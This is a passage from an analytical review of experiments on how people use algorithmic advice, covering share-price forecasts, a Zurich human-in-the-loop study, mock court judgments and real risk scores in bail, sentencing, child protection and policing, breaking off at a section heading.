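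In the choosing task, people could not make small adjustments, so whenever they chose the bad algorithm's forecast, they took on its full error. People who had seen only their own practice errors chose it on 19.8% of charts. If they had picked those charts at random, their average error would have been about 0.802 × 6.551 + 0.198 × 12.359 = 7.70%. Their actual average error was 7.82%, so they showed no sign of knowing when the algorithm's forecast was more accurate than their own.

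### Whether freedom increased reliance on the bad algorithm

The experiment supports the discrimination claim for inexperienced people. One might go further and argue that the freedom to enter any number caused the over-reliance, because the clear difference in reliance on the two algorithms in the choosing task nearly disappeared in the free task.

Tse and colleagues do not compare the two tasks because each used different stocks. The free task was harder, as the errors of the last-price rule show, and nobody knows how the same people would have decided freely on the charts from the choosing task. Randomly assigning the stocks to the two tasks would have solved this problem.

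If we compare the tasks anyway, the figures don't suggest that freedom increased reliance on bad advice.

| Algorithm and preparation | Shift rate when choosing | Shift rate when deciding freely |
|---|---|---|
| Good, no practice | 0.624 | 0.515 |
| Bad, no practice | 0.476 | 0.469 |
| Bad, own errors shown | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Bad, own and algorithm's errors shown | 0.277 | 0.168 |

Reliance on the bad algorithm was slightly lower in the free task in all three groups, but none of the differences was significant. Inexperienced people discriminated less between the algorithms in the free task because they relied less on the good one. This loss of discrimination is uncertain, because it was much smaller in the 2021 repeat than in the original experiment. In the repeat, the difference in reliance between the two algorithms was 0.14 in the choosing task and 0.09 in the free task.

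The choosing task also left people free to reject the algorithm on every chart. Nobody had to accept its forecasts unchanged or stay within a few percent of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether people should be allowed to blend two forecasts than on whether they should make the final decision.

The bad algorithm's own average error in the free task was 13.4%, which is what people would have got by fully delegating to it. Inexperienced people who could change its forecasts had an average error of 10.1%, but it would have been 8.7% if they had never seen the forecasts. Being free to change the forecasts therefore reduced the harm from the bad algorithm but didn't eliminate it.

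### Picking half the time or splitting the difference

An average weight of about 0.5 in the free task might mean that people compromise, entering a number midway between their own estimate and the advice when they are unsure which to believe. This would explain why inexperienced people treated the good and bad algorithms alike, since choosing the midpoint gives the advice a weight of 0.5 whatever its quality.

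Tse and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that a tendency to compromise should make people rely more on the bad algorithm in the free task, which allows a middle answer, than in the choosing task, which does not. They found no significant difference between the tasks in any of the three groups with the bad algorithm, and conclude that compromise played no part.

This doesn't follow, because different behaviours can give the same average. Suppose one person's first forecast is always 100 and the algorithm's is always 120. In the choosing task, she takes 120 on half of the charts and keeps 100 on the rest, so her shift rate is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In the free task, she compromises on every chart by entering 110, and her rate is again 0.5. The test used by Tse and colleagues finds no difference between the two. Many such people would produce averages like the inexperienced group's 0.476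 and 0.469. The argument also depends on comparing the two tasks, which the researchers had declined to do a few paragraphs earlier.

The individual decisions would be better evidence on this than the averages. Many shift rates in the free task should lie near 0.5 if people compromise, but cluster at 0 and 1 if they mostly adopt one forecast or the other. The researchers have made their data public, so anyone could check this. However, people can't always have chosen the midpoint after practice, because the average weight on the bad algorithm fell to 0.17.

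### Blending is at least as accurate as picking at random

It matters which of these behaviours people follow, because blending two forecasts is safer than picking between them blindly. Let e_h be the error of the person's forecast and e_a the error of the algorithm's, with a minus sign for forecasts that are too low. Someone who blends with weight w on the algorithm has the error (1 − w)·e_h + w·e_a. Someone who picks the algorithm at random with probability w has an expected absolute error of (1 − w)·|e_h| + w·|e_a|. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

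|(1 − w)·e_h + w·e_a| ≤ (1 − w)·|e_h| + w·|e_a|

This holds for every chart, so it also holds for the average over all charts. The two sides are equal when both forecasts miss in the same direction. Blending is better when one forecast is too high and the other too low, as long as w is neither 0 nor 1. With forecasts of 100 and 120 and a true price of 110, either pick is off by 10 and the midpoint is right. If the true price is 130, the picks are off by 30 and 10, an average of 20, and the midpoint is also off by 20.

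As an exception, picking one of the two forecasts at random can earn more than blending them, because the pay rule gives nothing for any error above 20%. For example, if the person's forecast is 15% too low and the algorithm's is 45% too low, the midpoint is 30% too low and earns nothing, but a random pick has an even chance of earning 50 points.

As a rough check, the next table uses the published averages to compare people's actual errors with those they would have made by picking at random at the same average rate.

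| Group | Choosing: random picks | Choosing: actual | Free: random picks | Free: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no practice | 6.5% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| Good, own errors shown | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Good, both errors shown | 6.2% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Bad, no practice | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Bad, own errors shown | 7.7% | 7.8% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Bad, both errors shown | 8.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

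In the free task, all six groups did better than random picks. This may have taken no skill, since blending two forecasts cancels some of their errors. In the choosing task, beating random picks requires some link between people's choices and the errors. People might recognise the charts on which the algorithm is closer, or the weakest forecasters might rely on it most. Two of the three groups with the bad algorithm did no better than random picks in this task.

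A person who can tell which forecast is closer should pick it. If the true price is 118, choosing 120 over 100 leaves an error of 2, while the midpoint leaves an error of 8. But for people who can't tell, having to choose one forecast or the other doesn't protect against bad advice. Their expected error will be at least as large as if they had blended the two forecasts with the same average weight. The people with the bad algorithm hurt their accuracy by giving it too much weight.

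### Paying for the algorithm's advice

Everyone in this experiment received the algorithm's forecasts free. Tse and colleagues suggested that charging for advice could solve the problem of over-reliance, because people might refuse to pay for poor advice. They also thought that over-reliance might fade with experience. The same three researchers and Wenxin Zhou have since tested both ideas in two experiments with the same kind of share-price charts, reported in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026).

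In the first, 311 students made ten forecasts and then said how much they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, for advice on each of the same charts. One group could buy an algorithm's forecasts, another the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third the average forecast of 233 students. The students got no information about how accurate these sources were. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, students lost one point for each percentage point of error, and everyone had 10 extra points per chart to spend on advice.

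The computer drew a random price for each chart. If a participant's limit was at least as high as the price, the participant bought the advice at that price. Because the limit did not affect the price, participants did best to set it at what the advice was worth to them. A higher limit risked overpaying, and a lower one risked missing a bargain.

| Source of advice | Average limit | Change in forecast score after buying | Change in payoff after buying |
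|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.970 | +0.069 | −3.076 |
| Analysts | 4.212 | +0.939 | −2.166 |
| Students | 3.016 | +1.208 | −1.430 |

The last two columns give the average change in points per chart. People offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was the least accurate of the three sources. The difference between their offers for the algorithm and for the analysts was only marginally significant. Buyers moved about 0.8 of the way toward the algorithm's or the analysts' forecasts, compared with 0.57 for the students'. These rates leave out the roughly 10% of cases in which people moved away from the advice or overshot it. Hanaki and colleagues calculate that buyers of the algorithm's advice would have lost points on average at any limit above zero.

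Participants who offered more for advice didn't give it more weight once they had it. This suggests that the high shift rates were not just an attempt to get their money's worth. The rates are well above those for free advice in the 2024 article, but the comparison is rough because everyone in that study saw the advice and its stated error.

The first experiment gave people little chance to learn, since they stated a limit only twice and saw few details of how the advice had performed. In February 2026, the researchers ran a second one with 201 participants and 20 rounds. In every round, participants stated a new limit and then saw the true price, the advice, all the errors and how the advice had affected their payoff. They saw the advice even if they hadn't bought it, so people with low limits could learn about it too. Participants also had to earn their spending money by moving sliders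 on a screen, in case people had been careless with points they got for free.

The limits were lower this time. In the first round, people who read a detailed description of the source offered an average of 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts. These limits did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the label "algorithm" or "human expert". The limits also fell by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 points per round, but not enough to stop people losing points by buying advice.

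Participants meanwhile became better forecasters. In the groups offered the algorithm, the average score of the first forecast rose from 12.7 points in the first ten rounds to 14.5 in the last ten. This left the algorithm less room to improve their forecasts, and in the last ten rounds buying its advice no longer produced a detectable gain in accuracy. Hanaki and colleagues found that people raised the most they would pay for the algorithm when its advice had improved their forecasts, with little regard for whether the improvement had covered the price.

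In the 2024 experiment, people with the bad algorithm made their forecasts worse by following it. The buyers' mistake was to pay more for the advice than it was worth to them, so they lost points even though their forecasts did not get worse on average.

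## Delegating or adjusting: a Zurich experiment on keeping a human in the loop

Everyone in the share-price experiments was free to reject the algorithm's forecasts, so those experiments can't show how people would have done if they had been required to accept them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared people who had full discretion with people who had none. Those with discretion were more willing to use the algorithm, but their predictions were slightly less accurate. They were also less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors than those with smaller errors.

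### A choice between a model and another person

In autumn 2021, 292 people took part online, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. They did the task that Dietvorst's team had used, predicting American pupils' percentile scores on a maths test from nine facts about each pupil. Because they were in Switzerland, they also got explanations of unfamiliar items such as the PSAT, a preliminary version of an American college-entrance test. Everyone predicted scores for the same 20 pupils in the same order.

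The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to full delegation and 184 to a human-in-the-loop group. Before each block of five pupils, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The model was the one Dietvorst's team had built, and the human recommendations came from 200 Americans who had done the task earlier. Under delegation, the recommendation automatically became the participant's prediction. In the human-in-the-loop group, the recommendation was filled in for participants, who could submit it or change it to any number.

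Sele and Chugunova had participants choose between a model and a human adviser, rather than between the model and their own forecasts, so that overconfidence would not be mistaken for a dislike of algorithms. They told participants that both advisers were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For each pupil, they also picked human estimates within 2 percentiles of the model's, so participants got almost the same number whichever adviser they chose. Participants did not know the estimates were this close.

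In each block, people in the human-in-the-loop group had a 40% chance of receiving recommendations from the source they had not chosen, and the screen always showed which source they had. This let the researchers test whether people correct recommendations better when they prefer the source, and they found no sign that people do.

Each person's bonus depended on one randomly drawn prediction. The bonus was 15 Swiss francs if the prediction was within 5 percentiles of the true score, 3 francs less for every further 5 percentiles, and nothing for errors above 25. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback during the experiment because in many real uses of algorithms nobody learns straight away whether a prediction was right.

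### More choices of the algorithm, and more confidence

People who had to delegate chose the algorithm in 66% of cases. The human-in-the-loop group chose it 7 percentage points more often, and most of the difference came from people who chose the algorithm all four times.

Sele and Chugunova report a p-value of 0.01 for this difference. Treating all 1,168 choices as independent gives about the same value, but each person made four of them and many chose the same source every time, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The groups also differed in more than the right to adjust. Delegators always got the source they chose, while those who could adjust got it only 60% of the time. For those who could adjust, asking for the algorithm was still the best way to get it, but a careless choice mattered less.

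The increase is much smaller than the 21 to 30 points in the earlier online experiments, where people could reject the model and make their own forecasts. In Zurich, people who delegated gave up control even if they chose the other person.

At the end of the experiment, people in the human-in-the-loop group rated their confidence in their own predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who had delegated. Both groups had more confidence in the algorithm's recommendations (57) than in those from other participants (46), even though they had read that the two were equally accurate.

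### How people changed the recommendations

The extra confidence was misplaced. Delegated predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, while predictions that people could adjust were off by 18.0 (p = 0.04). Since the recommendations were nearly identical in the two groups, people's adjustments must account for most of the difference.

People changed 63% of the recommendations, although the number was already filled in and it was easy to click through without thinking. The average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged recommendations as zero. Each percentile of change moved a prediction either one percentile closer to the true score or one percentile further from it. Since the average error rose by 0.6 percentiles, about 3.75 of the 6.9 percentiles must have been away from the true score, including any overshooting, and about 3.15 toward it.

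Sele and Chugunova then looked at which recommendations people changed. They counted the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles from the true score, as large errors.

| Error of the recommendation | Share changed | Average change when people made one | Average change including zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 percentiles | 64% | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| 26 percentiles or more | 60% | 9.6 | 5.8 |

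The last column is the product of the two before it. The gaps are small, but a useful monitor would produce large gaps in the opposite direction. Even if every change to a large error had gone the right way, a recommendation off by 26 percentiles would still have been off by about 20 on average. The pattern was the same for both sources and when the researchers used the exact size of the error instead of a cut-off. They conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

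A prediction that was off by more than 25 percentiles earned no bonus, so people could only gain financially by changing a recommendation that was this far off. They evidently didn't know which recommendations those were.

### How blind adjustments add error

Suppose a participant sees recommendations for two pupils, Mia and Leo. Mia's is nearly right and Leo's is far too low. The participant changes Mia's by 11 percentiles and Leo's by 10, close to the averages in the experiment, but has no idea whether to move either one up or down.

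| | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 60 | 80 |
| Recommendation | 58 | 50 |
| Error if he leaves it alone | 2 | 30 |
| Error if he moves it up | 9 | 20 |
| Error if he moves it down | 13 | 40 |
| Average error after a blind change | 11 | 30 |

Under delegation, the average error for the two pupils is 16. Blind changes raise it to 20.5, and all of the increase comes from Mia, whose recommendation was fine. Leo's error stays just as large on average, because raising his recommendation reduces the error by as much as lowering it increases it. A participant who left Mia's recommendation alone and raised Leo's by 10 would have had an average error of 11.

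More generally, suppose a recommendation is off by e and someone moves it by d, with an equal chance of moving it up or down. The average error is then the larger of e and d. Blind changes therefore increase the average error when e is less than d and leave it unchanged otherwise.

The participants in Zurich probably had some sense of which way to adjust the recommendations, but too little to make up for the good ones they made worse. If the errors of the recommendations roughly followed a bell curve, blindly changing 63% of the recommendations by 11 percentiles would have raised the average error by about 1.4 percentiles. The actual increase was 0.6.

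### Smaller changes to the algorithm's recommendations

People changed recommendations from the algorithm about as often as those from other participants, but when they made a change, they moved the algorithm's recommendations by about 10.5 percentiles and the human ones by about 11.4. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as automation bias. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, also called *Putting a Human in the Loop*, they write that people were less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations, but the article shows only that the changes were smaller.

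Predictions based on the algorithm's recommendations were off by 18.3 percentiles on average, compared with 17.7 for those based on human recommendations, but the difference was not significant. Sele and Chugunova nevertheless suggest that people may find algorithmic recommendations particularly hard to correct. Their own estimates give this little support, because the gap between the sources was about 0.8 percentiles where people submitted the recommendation unchanged and only 0.3 where they changed it. Poor corrections therefore can't be the main cause. People might have left more of the algorithm's bad recommendations unchanged, but chance would explain the gap just as well.

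### What over-reliance means in this experiment

People who delegate rely on the recommendation completely, so giving them discretion can only lower their adherence to it. In the Zurich experiment, discretion did lower adherence, and predictions got worse as a result. On average, the people in the loop relied on the recommendations too little and would have done better to leave every number unchanged.

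Over-reliance here can only mean leaving a bad recommendation unchanged, or changing it too little, when a better correction was possible. The same person can over-rely on Leo's recommendation and needlessly change Mia's.

We also can't easily tell how much people over-relied on the recommendation, because nobody made a forecast before seeing it. Without a first forecast, we can't calculate a shift rate or check whether people's own forecasts for the badly misjudged pupils would have been more accurate.

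People who were free to change anything did not pick out the bad recommendations, which supports the discrimination claim, at least for this task. The results don't support the causal claim, because the people without discretion had to follow all the bad advice.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight even when they know something it doesn't. This habit could explain the pattern. Someone with it would change a recommendation a lot when it was far from their own prediction and only a little when it was close, regardless of the true score. It might also be why people in Zurich were less likely to change very low and very high recommendations, if those pupils looked obviously weak or strong to them too. The habit doesn't explain why they left 37% of the recommendations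 exactly as they were. The pre-filled number probably contributed to that.

### Students with the same nine facts as the model

As in the original test-score experiments, participants knew only the nine facts that the model used, so they had very little chance of spotting its large errors. When a reasonably good model's prediction is off by 30 percentiles, it is usually because the pupil is atypical in some way that those facts don't reveal. I expect almost anyone would miss such errors, however carefully they checked.

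In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who did know more than the algorithm, because they had its automated warnings and also met their students in person. The researchers estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked, such as a student's money troubles or career plans. The estimate is generous, because it rests on a statistical test that skilled targeting has to pass but that other behaviour could pass too. Sele and Chugunova point out that an algorithm may instead use far more information than a person can take in, which leaves the person in a worse position to correct it than the Zurich participants were.

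The small number of pupils is a more serious problem for the central finding. A quarter of 20 pupils is five, so the comparison between large and small errors is essentially between about five pupils and the other fifteen. The study has 3,680 predictions from the human-in-the-loop group, and its statistical tests allow for differences between the people who made them, but not for whether another five badly misjudged pupils would have produced the same result. If several of the five in the study had very high or very low recommendations, which people tended to leave alone, that could account for the whole gap. The finding that people did not correct large errors any more than small ones seems fairly safe to me. The stronger finding, that they corrected large errors less, needs to be tested again with many more pupils.

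The participants were also students judging teenagers in a foreign school system. Experts might do better, but Sele and Chugunova note that experts tend to rely less on advice, and relying less on it in this task would probably have made the predictions worse.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested real admissions officers on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. For each application, the officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave over 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale, yet showing an applicant's more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and treated the score as one input among many. Neither model was known to be worse, so the study can't show whether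 the officers would have caught a bad one. Lee and colleagues cite the Zurich experiment as an example of harm from "mechanical" oversight, but that description doesn't fit, because the Zurich participants could enter any number and changed most of the recommendations.

Experienced professionals may also fail to tell good AI advice from bad. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), a research group at the European Commission, human resources and banking professionals were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

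Feedback might have helped the students in Zurich a little by showing them that their changes were doing no good. If they had then stopped making changes, they would have matched the accuracy of full delegation. To beat it, they would have had to learn which kinds of pupil the model misjudged, which is much harder to do from 20 examples.

### The trade-off between uptake and accuracy

Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off in their results. Letting people adjust recommendations makes them more willing to use an algorithm, but can make the final decisions less accurate. They think the right balance depends on the decision, on how reliable the algorithm is and on what the human monitor knows. They conclude that putting a human in the loop by default may be a mistake, a point they direct partly at European legislators. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, similarly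 reports that human involvement tends to make decisions less accurate where AI systems outperform people.

The experiment measures this drawback. It could not have found the benefit, because the two sources were equally accurate and choosing the algorithm more often didn't improve anyone's predictions.

The right to adjust can improve overall accuracy only if people who refuse the algorithm use a less accurate method instead, and we can estimate how much less accurate that method must be. Suppose a school has the same rates of use and the same errors as the experiment, and staff who refuse the algorithm use a method with an average error of E percentiles.

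average error with delegation = 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × E

average error with adjustment = 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × E

Adjustment gives the smaller error if 0.07 × E is more than 13.14 − 11.48 = 1.66, which requires E to be above about 23.7 percentiles. When people in the last experiment by Dietvorst's team forecast on their own, they were off by 24.5. At that value of E, the right to adjust would barely reduce the average error. But if it raised use of the algorithm from 32% to 76%, as in the same team's laboratory experiment, the average error would fall from 22.2 to 19.6 percentiles. Whether the right to adjust reduces error overall depends heavily on how many people would otherwise refuse the algorithm.

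The participants strongly favoured human oversight. They were asked how often a human should stay in the loop when algorithms make important decisions about people, from 0 for never to 100 for always. Their average answer was 75, and over 30% answered 100. Sele and Chugunova suggest that participants either didn't realise that oversight could reduce accuracy or were willing to accept some loss of accuracy to keep it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants hadn't been told how their adjustments had turned out.

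## Mock court decisions: seeing the advice before or after judging

The Zurich participants saw each recommendation before making their own prediction, and they failed to pick out the worst ones. Perhaps people would catch more mistakes if they had to judge first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), which reports two experiments in which people judged fictional defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, and judging first did not detectably reduce this effect once they had seen the advice.

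Somebody who hears that a defendant is probably guilty before reading the testimony may look for incriminating statements and skim the rest. The advice may also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. People who judge first have to work through the evidence alone, and they then have their own answer to compare with the advice. If they have just chosen "low probability of guilt" and the system shows "high", they will almost certainly notice the conflict. But they might also become attached to their answer and reject good advice.

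### Three cases, one with wrong advice

The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, recruited online. Each judged a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. The AI system was fictitious and showed either a high or a low probability of guilt. Its output matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants did not know how often the system was wrong.

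Everyone read the statements first. Then 76 people saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low. On the next screen, which no longer showed the assessment, they gave their own judgment on the same scale. The other 74 gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment. The screen with the "confirm" and "modify" buttons imitated RisCanvi, which officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend.

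| Third case (wrong advice) | AI first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| With the AI's assessment on screen: correct | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| With the AI's assessment on screen: accepted it | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| With the AI's assessment on screen: chose "medium" | 46.1% | 43.2% |

The large gap in the top row compares people who had seen the wrong advice with people who had not seen it yet, so it shows only that wrong advice does harm, not that the order matters. To learn whether judging first protects people, we have to compare the groups after both have seen the advice. Chance could easily produce the difference between them at that point, 43.2% against 34.2% (p = 0.256). However, the sample was small, and the data are still compatible with a true benefit of over 20 percentage points.

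Among those who judged first, the share with the correct answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the AI's assessment. Few accepted it outright, and far more chose "medium", halfway between the witnesses and the AI. A court that counted only how often its staff accepted wrong recommendations would find a rate of 17% across both groups and miss the much larger number who gave a vaguer verdict than the evidence supported.

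Choosing "medium" may have been reasonable, because the AI had been right twice and participants could not know whether it had evidence they lacked. Also, no group judged the same case twice without advice, so part of the fall may come from the repeated question or the different screen rather than the advice.

Correct advice helped people in this experiment. Of those who saw it before judging, 63.2% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. If success in one case was independent of success in the other, these figures imply about 80% and 59% correct per case. The averages over all three cases are then about 65% and 62%, so people were about as accurate overall with advice that was right in two cases out of three as they were without it.

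### Nine cases with clearer evidence

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain. This version had nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three, though never in the first. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements and kept five clear ones per case to test whether wrong advice could mislead people even when the verdict was obvious. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

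| Witnesses point to | AI's assessment | Average judgment before seeing it | Average judgment after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Low (right) | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | High (right) | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 |

Each column comes from different people because each group gave this judgment only once. Wrong advice made a difference of 9 to 10 points, compared with 2 to 3.5 points for right advice. Neither difference for right advice was significant on its own. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice helps less than it may seem to, while wrong advice is critical because it increases human error.

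But right advice had little room to help, because people were already close to the correct end of the scale. If we treat "high" as 100 and "low" as 0, the group averages give rough shift rates of 0.11 and 0.16 for right advice and 0.12 and 0.11 for wrong advice. So people may have given both nearly the same weight, as the inexperienced share-price forecasters did. However, these rates depend heavily on what participants took "high" and "low" to mean. If they took them to mean 85 and 15, the rate rises to about 0.5 for right advice but only to about 0.15 for wrong advice. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

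Again, judging first made no detectable difference once people saw the advice. Of those who had judged first, 21.1% accepted at least one of the three wrong assessments, compared with 24.2% of the others. All three of these cases were judged correctly by 31.3% of those who had judged first and 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues write that the wrong advice lowered accurate judges' performance to the other group's level. Only the three-case experiment shows such a drop directly, because the nine-case experiment used the 100-point scale for people's own judgments and the three-point scale for their responses to the AI.

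Everyone read the statements before the AI's assessment appeared, so the harm can't have come from the advice steering people towards some statements and away from others. The advice may still have changed how they remembered or weighed what they had read, acted as an anchor, or counted as one more piece of evidence, but the data can't separate these explanations. They also can't show what happens when an official opens a file with the risk score at the top, because the score could then influence what the official reads. To test that, researchers would have to show some people the advice before the evidence and record which statements they open.

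### Predicting the behaviour of real defendants

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments with a working model and real cases whose outcomes were known. They trained the model on American defendants whom courts had released before trial, about 30% of whom were rearrested or failed to appear. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk read short profiles with the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%. They were free to follow the model or ignore it. Each prediction earned a score:

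score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or failed to appear and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 40% scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the outcome is 0 and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is 1. Higher scores earned more money.

In the first study, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people judged 25 defendants each. People who did not see a model's predictions scored 0.756 on average, those who saw them scored 0.786, and the model alone scored 0.807, so people who saw the predictions would on average have done better by copying them.

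Later that year, Green and Chen reported a larger study in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases under one of six conditions. In one condition, people predicted first and could revise their prediction after seeing the model's.

| Condition | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
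|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction shown from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judging first, before the model's prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judging first, after the model's prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Prediction shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In one of the remaining two conditions, the researchers filled in the model's prediction as the default answer, and in the other they explained which facts had raised or lowered it. Neither change made people significantly more accurate than showing them only the prediction.

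Judging first was the most accurate of the arrangements that involved a human, by a small but significant margin. But about 70% of its advantage over having no model for defendants (0.022 of 0.032), and 75% for loans, was present before people saw the prediction for the case they were judging. Green and Chen infer that people had learned how to judge later cases from the model's earlier predictions. Answering twice may also have made them think harder. Under either explanation, people could have scored higher on average without catching more of the model's errors.

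### Judging accuracy and adjusting reliance

Participants could not tell how accurate they or the model were. In the 554-person study, more confident people scored lower. The model's average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, depending on which 25 defendants a participant saw, but people's ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to that score. In the larger study, people's confidence did not rise with their own performance in any condition, and their ratings of the model did not rise with its performance. Among people who judged first, those who saw the model do better rated it lower.

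Most participants never learned the outcomes, so they had almost nothing to base these ratings on. But the group that saw the outcome after every case was no better at rating accuracy, and its predictions got worse. After seeing the first outcome, people predicted a risk of 0% far more often, apparently because every outcome they saw was either yes or no. In the share-price experiment, by contrast, people who learned their average error over ten practice charts relied much less on the bad algorithm.

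Green and Chen also found that people did not adjust their reliance to the model's performance. For each case, they compared how far the model had moved people's predictions with how well it had scored. Across five conditions and two settings, people relied significantly more on better predictions in only one of the ten comparisons and significantly less in three. The other six showed no relationship. Making their own judgment before seeing the model's advice did not change this pattern.

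These results support the discrimination claim, but the test is harsh because, as in Zurich, people knew little that the model didn't. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten defendants a 40% risk, about four of them will be rearrested or fail to appear, and the model will score poorly on those four. Poor scores therefore reflect chance as well as errors that a careful reader could have caught. In Agudo's study, the wrong advice plainly contradicted the witnesses, so it is better evidence on avoidable mistakes.

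The problem also occurs outside courts. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger (2026) compared AI advice with a method that keeps human and AI judgments independent, on ten datasets, including some on medical diagnosis and misinformation. The independent method did better on all ten, which Berger attributes to people's limited ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

### Racial bias in the use of the score

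People also used the model differently for Black and white defendants. In the 554-person study, when the model's prediction was higher than the average estimate of people without it, participants' predictions moved 0.68 of the way toward it for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the model's prediction was lower, they moved about 0.6 of the way for both. Participants also raised the model's prediction for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Green and Chen attribute this second gap to participants double-counting facts such as prior convictions, which were already included in the model's prediction and were more common among the Black defendants.

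Judging first reduced this bias in the larger study. Relative to the model's predictions, people who saw them from the start rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points higher than white ones. Among those who judged first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen report an even larger reduction, of 81.5%, in how unequally the model raised people's predictions. That comparison is less reliable because they measured the model's influence against each person's own first prediction in the judging-first group, but against other people's average prediction in the other groups.

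### From online participants to officials

All of these participants were laypeople. Agudo and colleagues defend this by citing Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) for the claim that laypeople and professionals behave alike. Green and Chen are more cautious. They write that their lay results "do not reflect the behaviors of experts making real decisions", but also give reasons to expect similarities, such as evidence that judges share many common biases.

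Direct comparisons are rare. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) gave a task based on RisCanvi to online workers and to a second group of students and professionals, some of whom use RisCanvi at work. The second group predicted more accurately, but both groups moved their predictions towards the algorithm's.

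Some patterns seen in lay people, including unequal responses to risk scores, also appear in studies of professionals alone. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with police or legal experience. The respondents expressed scepticism about algorithms, but when forecasting reoffending they used an algorithm's advice more than advice from peers or an experienced judge. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, tested 340 judges on simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

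The size of the effects is harder to generalize to real courts. In the 554-person study, people moved their predictions about 0.6 of the way toward the model's on average, whereas the review *Man and Machine* (2026) finds that AI tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The task may explain part of the difference. Online participants mostly predicted risk, while a judge also has to weigh a defendant's liberty and may accept the risk forecast without detaining the defendant because of it.

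## Officials who may override a risk score: child protection, courts and police

Unlike the online participants in mock court cases, officials who use risk scores at work often know things about a case that the score leaves out, and they may have to answer for a decision that ends badly. The extra knowledge should make their overrides more accurate, but fear of blame may stop them from overriding at all. In each deployment below, an official makes the final decision, although overriding the score takes more effort in some than in others.

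| Deployment | Who decides | What an override takes | How often officials override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-maltreatment hotline, Allegheny County | Call screeners | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores | 34% of those scores |
| Bail, a large mid-Atlantic American city | Judges | Nothing | 18% of recommendations |
| Sentencing for nonviolent felonies, Virginia | Judges | Nothing | Over half of recommendations to avoid jail or prison |
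| Bail, Kentucky | Judges | A few words by telephone | Roughly half of recommendations to require no money |
| Intimate-partner violence, Spain | Police officers | A judgment that the risk is higher | About 5% of scores |

### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

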